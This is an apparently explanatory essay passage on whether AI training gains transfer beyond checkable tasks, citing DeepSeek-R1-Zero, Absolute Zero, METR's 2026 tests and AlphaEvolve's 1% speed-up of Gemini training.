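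*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes an early example from a Chinese company. During one stage of training, its R1-Zero model went from solving 15.6% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition to 71%, without seeing human solutions. The model had already learned from a huge amount of human text, so unlike AlphaGo Zero, which its name recalls, it did not start from nothing.

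Self-play is harder to arrange outside games. A Go program that plays itself always has an opponent of equal strength, so practice never becomes too easy or too hard. Mathematics has no opponent, so someone has to supply problems of the right difficulty. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues had a single model invent short programming puzzles and then solve them, with a computer running the code to check the answers. The model also improved at mathematics, although it had practised only on code. This is encouraging evidence that skills can transfer between subjects, but both subjects have answers that a computer can check.

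Gains seem to transfer less well to tasks without a clear score. Results were poorer on judgement tasks in METR's harder tests of 2026, which is some evidence for this, but they come from a single set of tests and don't show that judgement has stopped improving.

AI research contains both kinds of work. A computer can measure whether a change makes training faster, but it can't so easily assess whether a research direction is worth a year of effort. DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. It found a faster way to do one calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models, which shortened their training by 1%. Unlike a better chess move, this gain speeds up AI development itself, though 1% is far from the doubling needed for each further 120 points under the Hex rule.
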